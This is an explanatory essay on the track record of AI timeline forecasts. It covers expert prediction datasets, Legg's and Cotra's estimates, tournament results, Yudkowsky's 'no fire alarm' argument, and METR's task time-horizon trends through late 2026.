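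Predictions that AI would need decades to reach a given ability have failed most clearly in mathematics. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the seven in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast this kind of progress in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". AI researchers have also been too optimistic about some tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists an older survey in which they expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans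 by mid-2021, but not to produce theorems publishable in top journals until 2066.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Foolish quotations are easy to find on either side, so it helps to look at many predictions at once. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had assembled by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

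Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint when a predictor gave a range, the stated year when a predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, and the median member's date when the prediction came from a group of experts. This makes the predictions easy to compare, but it can distort them. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that if one person says "in about 100 years" and another says "within about 100 years", their dates can end up 50 years apart, although they probably mean much the same thing.

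The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 from everyone else. The cynical explanation is that researchers who predict AI in twenty years get credit for working on something important and will probably have retired before anyone can check.

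Armstrong and Sotala found little sign of another cynical theory, that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait for AI.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their waiting times were spread much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not help in predicting dates. Psychological research on expertise had led them to expect this. People become good at judgements they make repeatedly and whose results they soon see, as chess players do, but nobody who forecasts general AI gets that kind of practice.

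They also separated "grind" from "insight". Project managers can often estimate how long a large amount of known work will take, but nobody can estimate well when a new idea will come. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis and took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not imminent. It remained unproven for another 14 years, until the proof found with Claude. Someone who forecasts AI by counting the insights still needed must now also guess how many of them AI will supply.

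### The misread spreadsheet

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column recording who was an expert, and that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how a person had reached a prediction. An AI researcher who built a model therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated researchers' opinions counted as an expert. Darrach, who wrote the Life article, was classed as an expert, and Good and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

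Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictors' occupation. Among researchers specializing in general AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The cluster was therefore real, but strongest among people with a professional interest in general AI.

AI Impacts also removed duplicates and survey summaries from the dataset, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for general-AI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The forecast therefore depends on whom one asks, and an 18-year gap between two groups of specialists gives little reason to trust either.

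Muehlhauser found a deeper problem, which is that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from close-knit futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The researchers had found only three individual predictions made from 1971 to 1992. Most AI scientists of those years had learned from the failures of the 1960s and avoided predicting dates.

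People who think AI is close are more likely to make public predictions about it, a bias MIRI acknowledged in the database it had commissioned. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates about a decade later. The popularity of "twenty years" may therefore reflect who makes public predictions as much as what researchers believe.

Many of the clustered predictions also haven't failed yet. A prediction of "16 to 25 years" made in 2011 meant 2027 to 2036. The old joke that AI is always twenty years away is true only if those predictions fail as well.

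### The interviews of 2011 and 2012

Twenty-three of the predictions come from a series of interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel. These make a better test than the rest of the collection because Kruel asked everyone much the same questions. He asked for the years by which they would give a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. According to AI Impacts, the median 50% date was 2031 among general-AI researchers and 2062 among other AI researchers.

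Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, gave 2017, 2027 and 2062. He called the figures unstable by a factor of about two, because he had doubled and halved them in the minutes he spent considering the question. Halving his middle estimate of 15 years gives about 2019, and doubling it gives 2042. When Kruel asked for a milestone that would indicate human-level AI was within five years, Demski declined to name one, saying that predictions about AI research had mostly been wrong.

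Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind a year earlier, gave 2018, 2028 and 2050. His forecast has hardly changed since. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview, he again put a 50% chance on general AI by 2028. In November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, provisionally 65%.

Legg told Patel that he had formed this view around 2001, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He expected computing power and the amount of data in the world to grow exponentially for decades, so anyone who found learning methods that could use more of both would benefit. He reasoned that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a system on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, which has since happened, and that general AI might follow.

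Keeping the same date for 15 years requires new evidence. Legg gave general AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, by about four percentage points a year, it reaches 42% by 2026. If general AI has not arrived by then, the other 58 points cover all later dates, and only eight of them fall in the next two years. With no other news, Legg should therefore have cut his chance for 2028 to about one in seven (8 ÷ 58). He raised it instead, so he must regard the progress since 2011 as very strong evidence that general AI is close.

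Other parts of his record are weaker. In a 2011 blog post he gave his forecast as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates) with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. If the curve starts at the end of 2011, it reaches 90% by about 2036, but in the interview he had given 2050 for 90%. He also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned. The nearest match, DeepMind's own Gato, appeared in 2022.

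The target may also have shifted. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg uses the term for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In 2011 Kruel asked him about "human-level" machines, a term Legg called rather vague. His forecast has stayed remarkably steady if he then meant something like minimal AGI, but it has slipped into the 2030s if he meant full AGI.

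Legg's steadiness is weak evidence on its own that the arrival of general AI can be predicted, because with dozens of predictions spread over a century, a few were bound to look good in 2026, and people remember those. Judging whole groups is fairer. If general AI arrives around 2030, the predictions of the general-AI researchers whom Kruel interviewed will have been some 30 years closer than those of the other AI researchers, which would be hard to explain by one lucky guess. Legg also gave his reasons in advance, and some of them have held up. That is decent evidence against the extreme view that nobody can say anything useful about the date. But his range ran from 2018 to 2050, so he never claimed to know the year.

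He was even vaguer about the danger. When Kruel asked about human extinction, Legg put the chance of it within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

### Cotra's model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned the argument from computing power into a detailed model for estimating when transformative AI would arrive. She defined transformative AI as AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

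Cotra used the human brain as her guide. If it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person of about 30 has lived for roughly 10⁹ seconds, then learning as much as that person might take 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. But a baby's brain starts with a structure that evolution produced, and an AI might have to make up for that too. Cotra's estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history was about 10⁴¹ operations, which is 100 million billion times as many. She gave most weight to figures between these two, based on how much training large neural networks seem to need. She combined them with assumptions about cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, and got a median date of about 2050.

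Two years later Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, ten years earlier than her previous estimate. AI had progressed quickly, but she had also lowered the bar somewhat, because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world. Her revision went in the opposite direction from Good's, who had moved his date later by more years than had passed between his predictions.

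Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected to the approach itself, arguing that Cotra had allowed for steady improvement in algorithms but not for a new kind of method that changes how much a given amount of computation can do. She could reply that anyone can change her assumptions one at a time and see how the date changes, which nobody can do with Minsky's "within a generation". But choosing the right assumptions still takes a great deal of judgement, because the starting figures span a factor of 10¹⁷.

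### Forecasts that people could check

Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked much sooner than forecasts of general AI. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict how AI would do on two hard benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI scored 50.3% on MATH, a result the forecasters had considered very unlikely, and that they underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that superforecasters made the largest errors, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best.

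Of the 172 questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament, 38 have resolved, and they show a similar pattern. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to AI developments that later occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
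| The score AI reached on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters gave these results a probability of 9.7% and the experts gave them 24.6%. All four results depended on better language models, so the forecasting errors were related. Anyone who underestimated the models in general would have given too low a probability on every row.

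Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the real price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical.

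Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual could not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The result covers all the subjects together, so it does not mean that extending the trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

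Accuracy on these questions did not show whose long-range views deserved more trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. Across the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the risks up to 2100 were all close to zero. The superforecasters' poor results on AI and good records elsewhere therefore do not settle whether they underestimate the danger or have it right.

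Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with events up to October 2026. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

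Todd judges that the heads of AI companies were the main group whose predictions were too optimistic, and only slightly so. Most of what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. That is a good record for people whom critics accuse of hype, but it covers only a short period of unusually fast progress, and the same optimism would have led to poor predictions in the 1960s.

Todd attributes his underestimates of AI progress to two mistakes. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to its old pace. He also misread early test scores. On many tests, rising from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as rising from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one sooner than one might expect. Forecasters can correct such mistakes once they notice them, and Todd says his own forecasts improved after he noticed his.

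### Which way do the errors run?

People who remember Simon's forecast tend to conclude that AI forecasters are too optimistic, while people who remember the Olympiad gold conclude the opposite. Both conclusions depend partly on which forecasts can be checked. Until general AI exists, a forecast of its arrival date can be proven wrong only if that date passes without it. All 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were therefore too early. A 1960 forecast of 2150 may have been just as wrong, but nobody can tell yet.

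Lists of AI's achievements are biased the other way. Each achievement makes news when it happens, and journalists then look up the experts who thought it was decades off. When an expected achievement doesn't happen, such as AI folding laundry by 2021, few people write about it. The tournament is better evidence than either kind of anecdote, because its organisers chose the questions in 2022 without knowing the answers. Forecasters clearly tended to expect too little progress, both on its AI questions and in Steinhardt's contests.

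The errors have also been large relative to the length of the forecasts. Simon expected chess to take ten years, and it took forty. The researchers expected a Millennium-type problem to take 30 years, but it took less than two, and Todd's five-year forecast for FrontierMath came true in about one. A government that planned around any of these dates would have acted far too early or far too late.

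Better forecasts of test scores would not settle when general AI will arrive, because a system can pass examinations without being able to do most people's jobs. Some forecasts about the wider world have been accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he reports none. The surprises on benchmarks are a good reason to take early dates for general AI seriously, but we cannot tell from them how much work remains between a high score and a system that can do nearly everything.

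Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that companies and investors keep money coming in by placing their promises in a vague, distant future where nobody can check them. This criticism fits John McCarthy's forecast better than Legg's. McCarthy, who helped to found the field with Simon and Minsky, said in 1977 that AI might take "five to 500 years", so its failure to arrive in his lifetime could not have proved him wrong. Legg's forecast is easier to judge because it gives a date, but a miss would not settle whether it was a bad forecast. He told Patel that people will say he was wrong if 2029 comes without general AI, although he had only ever given it a 50% chance.

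The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who formulated the orthogonality thesis, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The question depends on Bostrom's opinion because there is no agreed test for general AI, so people who disagree with him may still dispute whether it has arrived.

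## Why might the date be so hard to predict?

The forecasters who missed by decades in both directions may have been careless, but Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives a more discouraging explanation. It argues that almost nobody, including most of the people working on it, can see a development like general AI coming until the last year or two before it arrives. Yudkowsky also predicted that no event short of general AI itself would get everyone to agree that it was close.

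Yudkowsky was answering people who wanted to postpone safety work until AI was nearer. Their plan depended on a signal that it was time to begin, and he thought they would never get one.

### Smoke and alarms

The title refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Among students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only one of the ten students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it. When three real students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. The sample of ten is small, but Yudkowsky had read several replications and variations and judged the effect very large.

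The standard explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so they stay calm and glance at the others, who are staying calm for the same reason. A fire alarm lets people walk out without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else heard it. It has this effect even though, as Yudkowsky points out, an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door.

His claim is about agreement, so there could still be plenty of evidence that general AI is near. He suggests a test for anyone who thinks that a 50% chance of general AI within some number of years is too uncertain to act on. They can imagine that everyone else on Earth also believes the 50% and thinks it right to act. If acting now then feels much easier, their hesitation was mostly about other people's opinions rather than the date.

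### Why the people doing the work might not know

When researchers judge that a breakthrough is fifty years away, they often mean only that they can't see how to achieve it. Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years off or two. He thinks we can learn very little from such an estimate. He doesn't treat it as a sign that the breakthrough is near, because people also said "fifty years" when the wait was fifty years.

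The date also depends on what the best-informed group knows, while most experts judge by what they know themselves. In 2026, for example, METR, which tests AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the main estimate, which concerns Anthropic's scores on an index of AI tests. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Outside forecasters therefore can't check METR's conclusion.

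Secrecy is only part of the problem. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain even with access to it.

The date is also hard to predict because researchers' tools keep improving. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do with neural networks to become something one computer science graduate can do in a week. The most common answer was five years. Researchers who call general AI distant because their work is difficult are usually thinking of this year's tools. Their work will also keep feeling difficult until general AI arrives, because companies don't pay leading engineers to do what has become easy. Researchers' tools now include AI agents. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives examples of agents that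 wrote a C compiler or moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

Yudkowsky argues that people who confidently predict that general AI is far off aren't relying on a model of AI progress. He heard a panel of famous researchers agree that it was very far off, and asked them to name the least impressive AI achievement they were very confident would not happen within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%, and within months somebody had reached about 70%.

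It is worth asking forecasters what AI will still be unable to do in two years, because anyone who knows what will remain impossible for ten years should be able to name something. Survey evidence also casts doubt on confident late dates, since researchers' median dates move by decades with the wording of the question. But the argument applies equally to confident early dates. People who do answer such questions can also be badly wrong, as the superforecasters were about AI winning an Olympiad gold medal.

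### Flight and fission

Yudkowsky's historical evidence comes from aviation and nuclear physics, and the details matter more than the famous one-line versions.

In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. An authorised biography from 1943 gives the figure as a thousand years, so neither number looks like a considered forecast. Wilbur made the remark on the way home from a bad season in which their new glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, found that the published data had misled them, and designed better wings. Wilbur's despair was reasonable given what he knew in August, but this work had made it out of date by the end of the year.

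In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was thinking of experiments that fired particles at atoms, and he was right that these could never produce more energy than they used, because nearly all the particles missed. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a different method, a chain reaction in which each split atom releases neutrons that split others. He applied for a patent in 1934. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford took the danger more seriously in private, and had advised a senior British official to keep an eye on it.

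The example of Enrico Fermi is weaker than Yudkowsky makes it sound. Yudkowsky says that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before Fermi built the first one. The story comes from Szilard's recollections, in which Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Within weeks, experiments by Fermi's and Szilard's teams showed that uranium releases spare neutrons, and Fermi changed his mind.

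Someone who gives an event a 10% chance has not made much of an error if it happens. Fermi's mistake, if he made one, was to treat 10% as small enough to ignore. Szilard had the same information and was far more worried, so at least one insider saw it coming, but everybody else had trouble knowing which physicist to believe.

Yudkowsky also picked these cases because they are surprising, and other technologies have taken longer than experts predicted. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades, and no power station runs on fusion yet. Herbert Simon's forecasts for AI were also too optimistic. To learn how reliable an expert's "not for fifty years" is, somebody would have to gather many such statements without knowing how they turned out, and count how many failed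 within five years. Three anecdotes can't supply that rate, but they do show that an insider's pessimism can be very weak evidence, so it can't prove that there is plenty of time.

In each case the surprise came from a missing piece of knowledge, such as the correct lift of a wing or the number of spare neutrons. After physicists measured the neutrons, building a reactor was still very hard, but they knew much better what they had to do. This matches Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between insight and grind. How predictable general AI is may depend on whether it still needs insight or grind.

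### If it needs an insight

Suppose general AI is waiting for one idea, and that each year there is a 1 in 20 chance that somebody has it. This is like rolling a 20-sided die once a year until it shows a 1. The chance of success within n years is

1 − (19/20)ⁿ

which gives about 23% for five years, 51% for fourteen and 64% for twenty. The average wait is 20 years. After ten years without a 1, the average wait is still 20 years, because the die doesn't remember earlier rolls. A forecaster who understands the die perfectly will say "20 years on average" every year, including the year before it happens.

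In such a world, the old joke that AI is always twenty years away would be a good forecast. But a minister who heard "20 years on average" would be seriously mistaken to conclude that there were 20 years to prepare, because general AI would have nearly a one in four chance of arriving before the end of a five-year parliament.

Nobody knows the yearly chance that general AI will arrive, so each year without it is evidence that the chance is lower. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 20 or 1 in 200. The probability of twenty years without success is 36% in the first case and 90% in the second, so after such a wait the probability that the chance is 1 in 20 falls from 50% to 28%. Forecasters who saw nothing happen should have pushed their dates back, as I. J. Good did in the 1960s.

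The die is a poor model of AI since about 2019, though, because research now produces partial results all the time, while rolling a die makes no gradual progress toward a 1.

### If it is mostly grind

The strongest reply to Yudkowsky is that some of what drives AI progress is fairly regular. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds a genuine signal in trends in computing power, which follow the economics of hardware, and in capital investment, where well-informed people are betting their own money. The "scaling laws" that relate a model's size and training to its performance have also held up well. If continued scaling leads to general AI, we can at least ask when the scale will be large enough.

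The best-known attempt to measure progress directly is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model may finish much faster, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an AI can work alone.

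METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. Each AI then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time, which can be written as

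p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

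On this measure, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, with faster growth recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added longer tasks in January 2026, puts the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written soon afterwards, gives a figure of about 3.5 months (roughly 105 days), which multiplies the horizon by about ten each year.

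These trends make it easy to calculate a date. To grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, the horizon has to increase 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). Seven doublings take about two years at 105 days each, or about four years at seven months each. Counting from May 2026, AI would reach the one-year horizon in spring 2028 or in mid-2030.

A range of two years is remarkably narrow for this subject. If the trend could be trusted, Yudkowsky would be wrong.

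### What the trend leaves open

Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as general AI. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that it has to be very long. A one-hour debugging job is very hard to split among several people, because each step depends on the last. But a team can split a year-long project into parts, and usually should. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, AI agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some agents directing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

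The table shows how long each threshold would take to reach, starting from 16 hours.

| Threshold | Doublings | At 105 days each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two working weeks) | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 7 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 10.3 | 3 years | 6 years |

Fast exponential growth makes large disagreements about the threshold fairly unimportant. Requiring ten years of work instead of one delays the date by only one to two years. Errors in the horizons matter less for the same reason. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the fast pace, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date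 by about four months. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning tasks, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, three times METR's figure, but finds a similar doubling time of about five months.

The date therefore depends on the pace of progress, and the evidence on pace is much worse. A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In METR's revised figures, the best models crossed that easier range between early 2023, when GPT-4 was at under 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at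 an hour. Part of the well-known acceleration may therefore come from the way progress is measured.

The actual pace of progress could also change. *METR Time Horizons* attributed much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it had become a large one. The essay's best guess was that the old pace would return in 2026 or 2027, though it allowed that progress could instead accelerate if AI began to speed up AI research. If the horizon trend sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR estimated for Anthropic's index, seven doublings would take about 13 months.

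People who follow these measurements for a living have struggled to predict them even a few months ahead. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably strong arguments that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. Cotra's forecast was then too low. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and by early March she expected more than 100 hours by December.

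By then METR was running out of long tasks. Its January set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those. Its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The two-year calculation therefore starts where the measurements stop being reliable.

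METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, without the slowdown that many expected. The models did much worse at work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

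AI's uneven ability across kinds of task matters more for the date than uncertainty about doubling times. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and METR's original tasks were of that kind. In January, METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. At the fast pace, computer use would take about one and a half to two years to reach today's horizons for programming and mathematics, if it improves as quickly as they do.

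In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that AI's performance on real work doesn't follow the benchmark trend. Naam compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI on their own staff's tasks. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam had to convert scores on another index into METR's units, and some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible for anyone. A fixed 33-fold gap would also put real work only about five doublings behind the benchmarks. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that slower growth continues, the benchmark trend can't be used to date general AI, however accurately it describes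 progress on benchmarks, but four months of data from one company are too little to show that it will continue.

RAND found that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions about timelines from the same data. Measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, have improved the data but haven't settled the disagreement. They make it much harder to claim confidently that general AI is at least fifty years away, but they don't show whether the remaining work needs only sustained effort or also new ideas.

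### Did 2026 sound the alarm?

Yudkowsky predicted that, shortly before the end, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and the objections have continued, as he predicted. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that we are now "in the singularity", the point at which AI progress is supposed to run out of human control. Eleven days later, Mapping Ignorance published *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). In September, Gebru and Bender (2026) dismissed the summer's hacking incidents as poor security and its mathematical results as less original than they looked, in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* for MIT Technology Review. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November made their second point much harder to defend.

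Less hostile observers also found reasons for doubt. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two lead its index of AI capabilities.

A signal chosen in advance might work better than a general impression, but people can still disagree about whether it has appeared. RAND proposes that planners revise any assumption that general AI is far off once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. According to Cotra, agents had done this by March 2026, at least for projects with very exact specifications. In June, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects of that length. In September, METR (2026) called Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step up from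 Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. A planner could honestly report that RAND's condition had been met or that it hadn't, and Yudkowsky expected any sign to be arguable in this way.

Yudkowsky wrongly expected the heads of major AI groups to write articles about the folly of worrying, and thought it would become respectable to call general AI ten years away only when the signs were blatant. Instead, the heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and by early 2025 Dario Amodei was openly discussing 2026 or 2027 as possible arrival dates. The smoke-filled room experiment is therefore a poor comparison. The students in it kept quiet because everyone else did, whereas people now disagree about AI loudly and in public.

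His prediction is also very hard to refute, because he asked for a sign that everyone knows and agrees on. Few dangers have met that standard. For decades after doctors had good evidence that smoking causes cancer, tobacco companies disputed it, but governments put warnings on cigarette packets anyway. The events of 2026 support the claim that agreement won't come about by itself, but they don't show that governments need agreement before they can act.

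Recent results don't show how much time is left. If general AI arrives in 2028, people will look back on AI's mathematical results in 2026 as the obvious warning, but if it arrives in 2045, they will point to METR's staff finding no useful tests among those the models designed. Scores on tasks like designing tests are probably a better guide to which date is closer to the truth than another doubling in performance on problems that a computer can mark.

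## What do forecasters say now, and how wide should the range be?

Forecasters who have seen the same benchmark results now give dates for general AI from 2027 to the second half of the century. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly predictions from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert's date for general AI was 2050 in the round from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

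The panel's definition is demanding. A company must be selling the system, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A system that outperformed nearly every lawyer and accountant but only the average architect would not meet the definition.

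The institute asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would arrive, so the date includes the time it takes to convince them.

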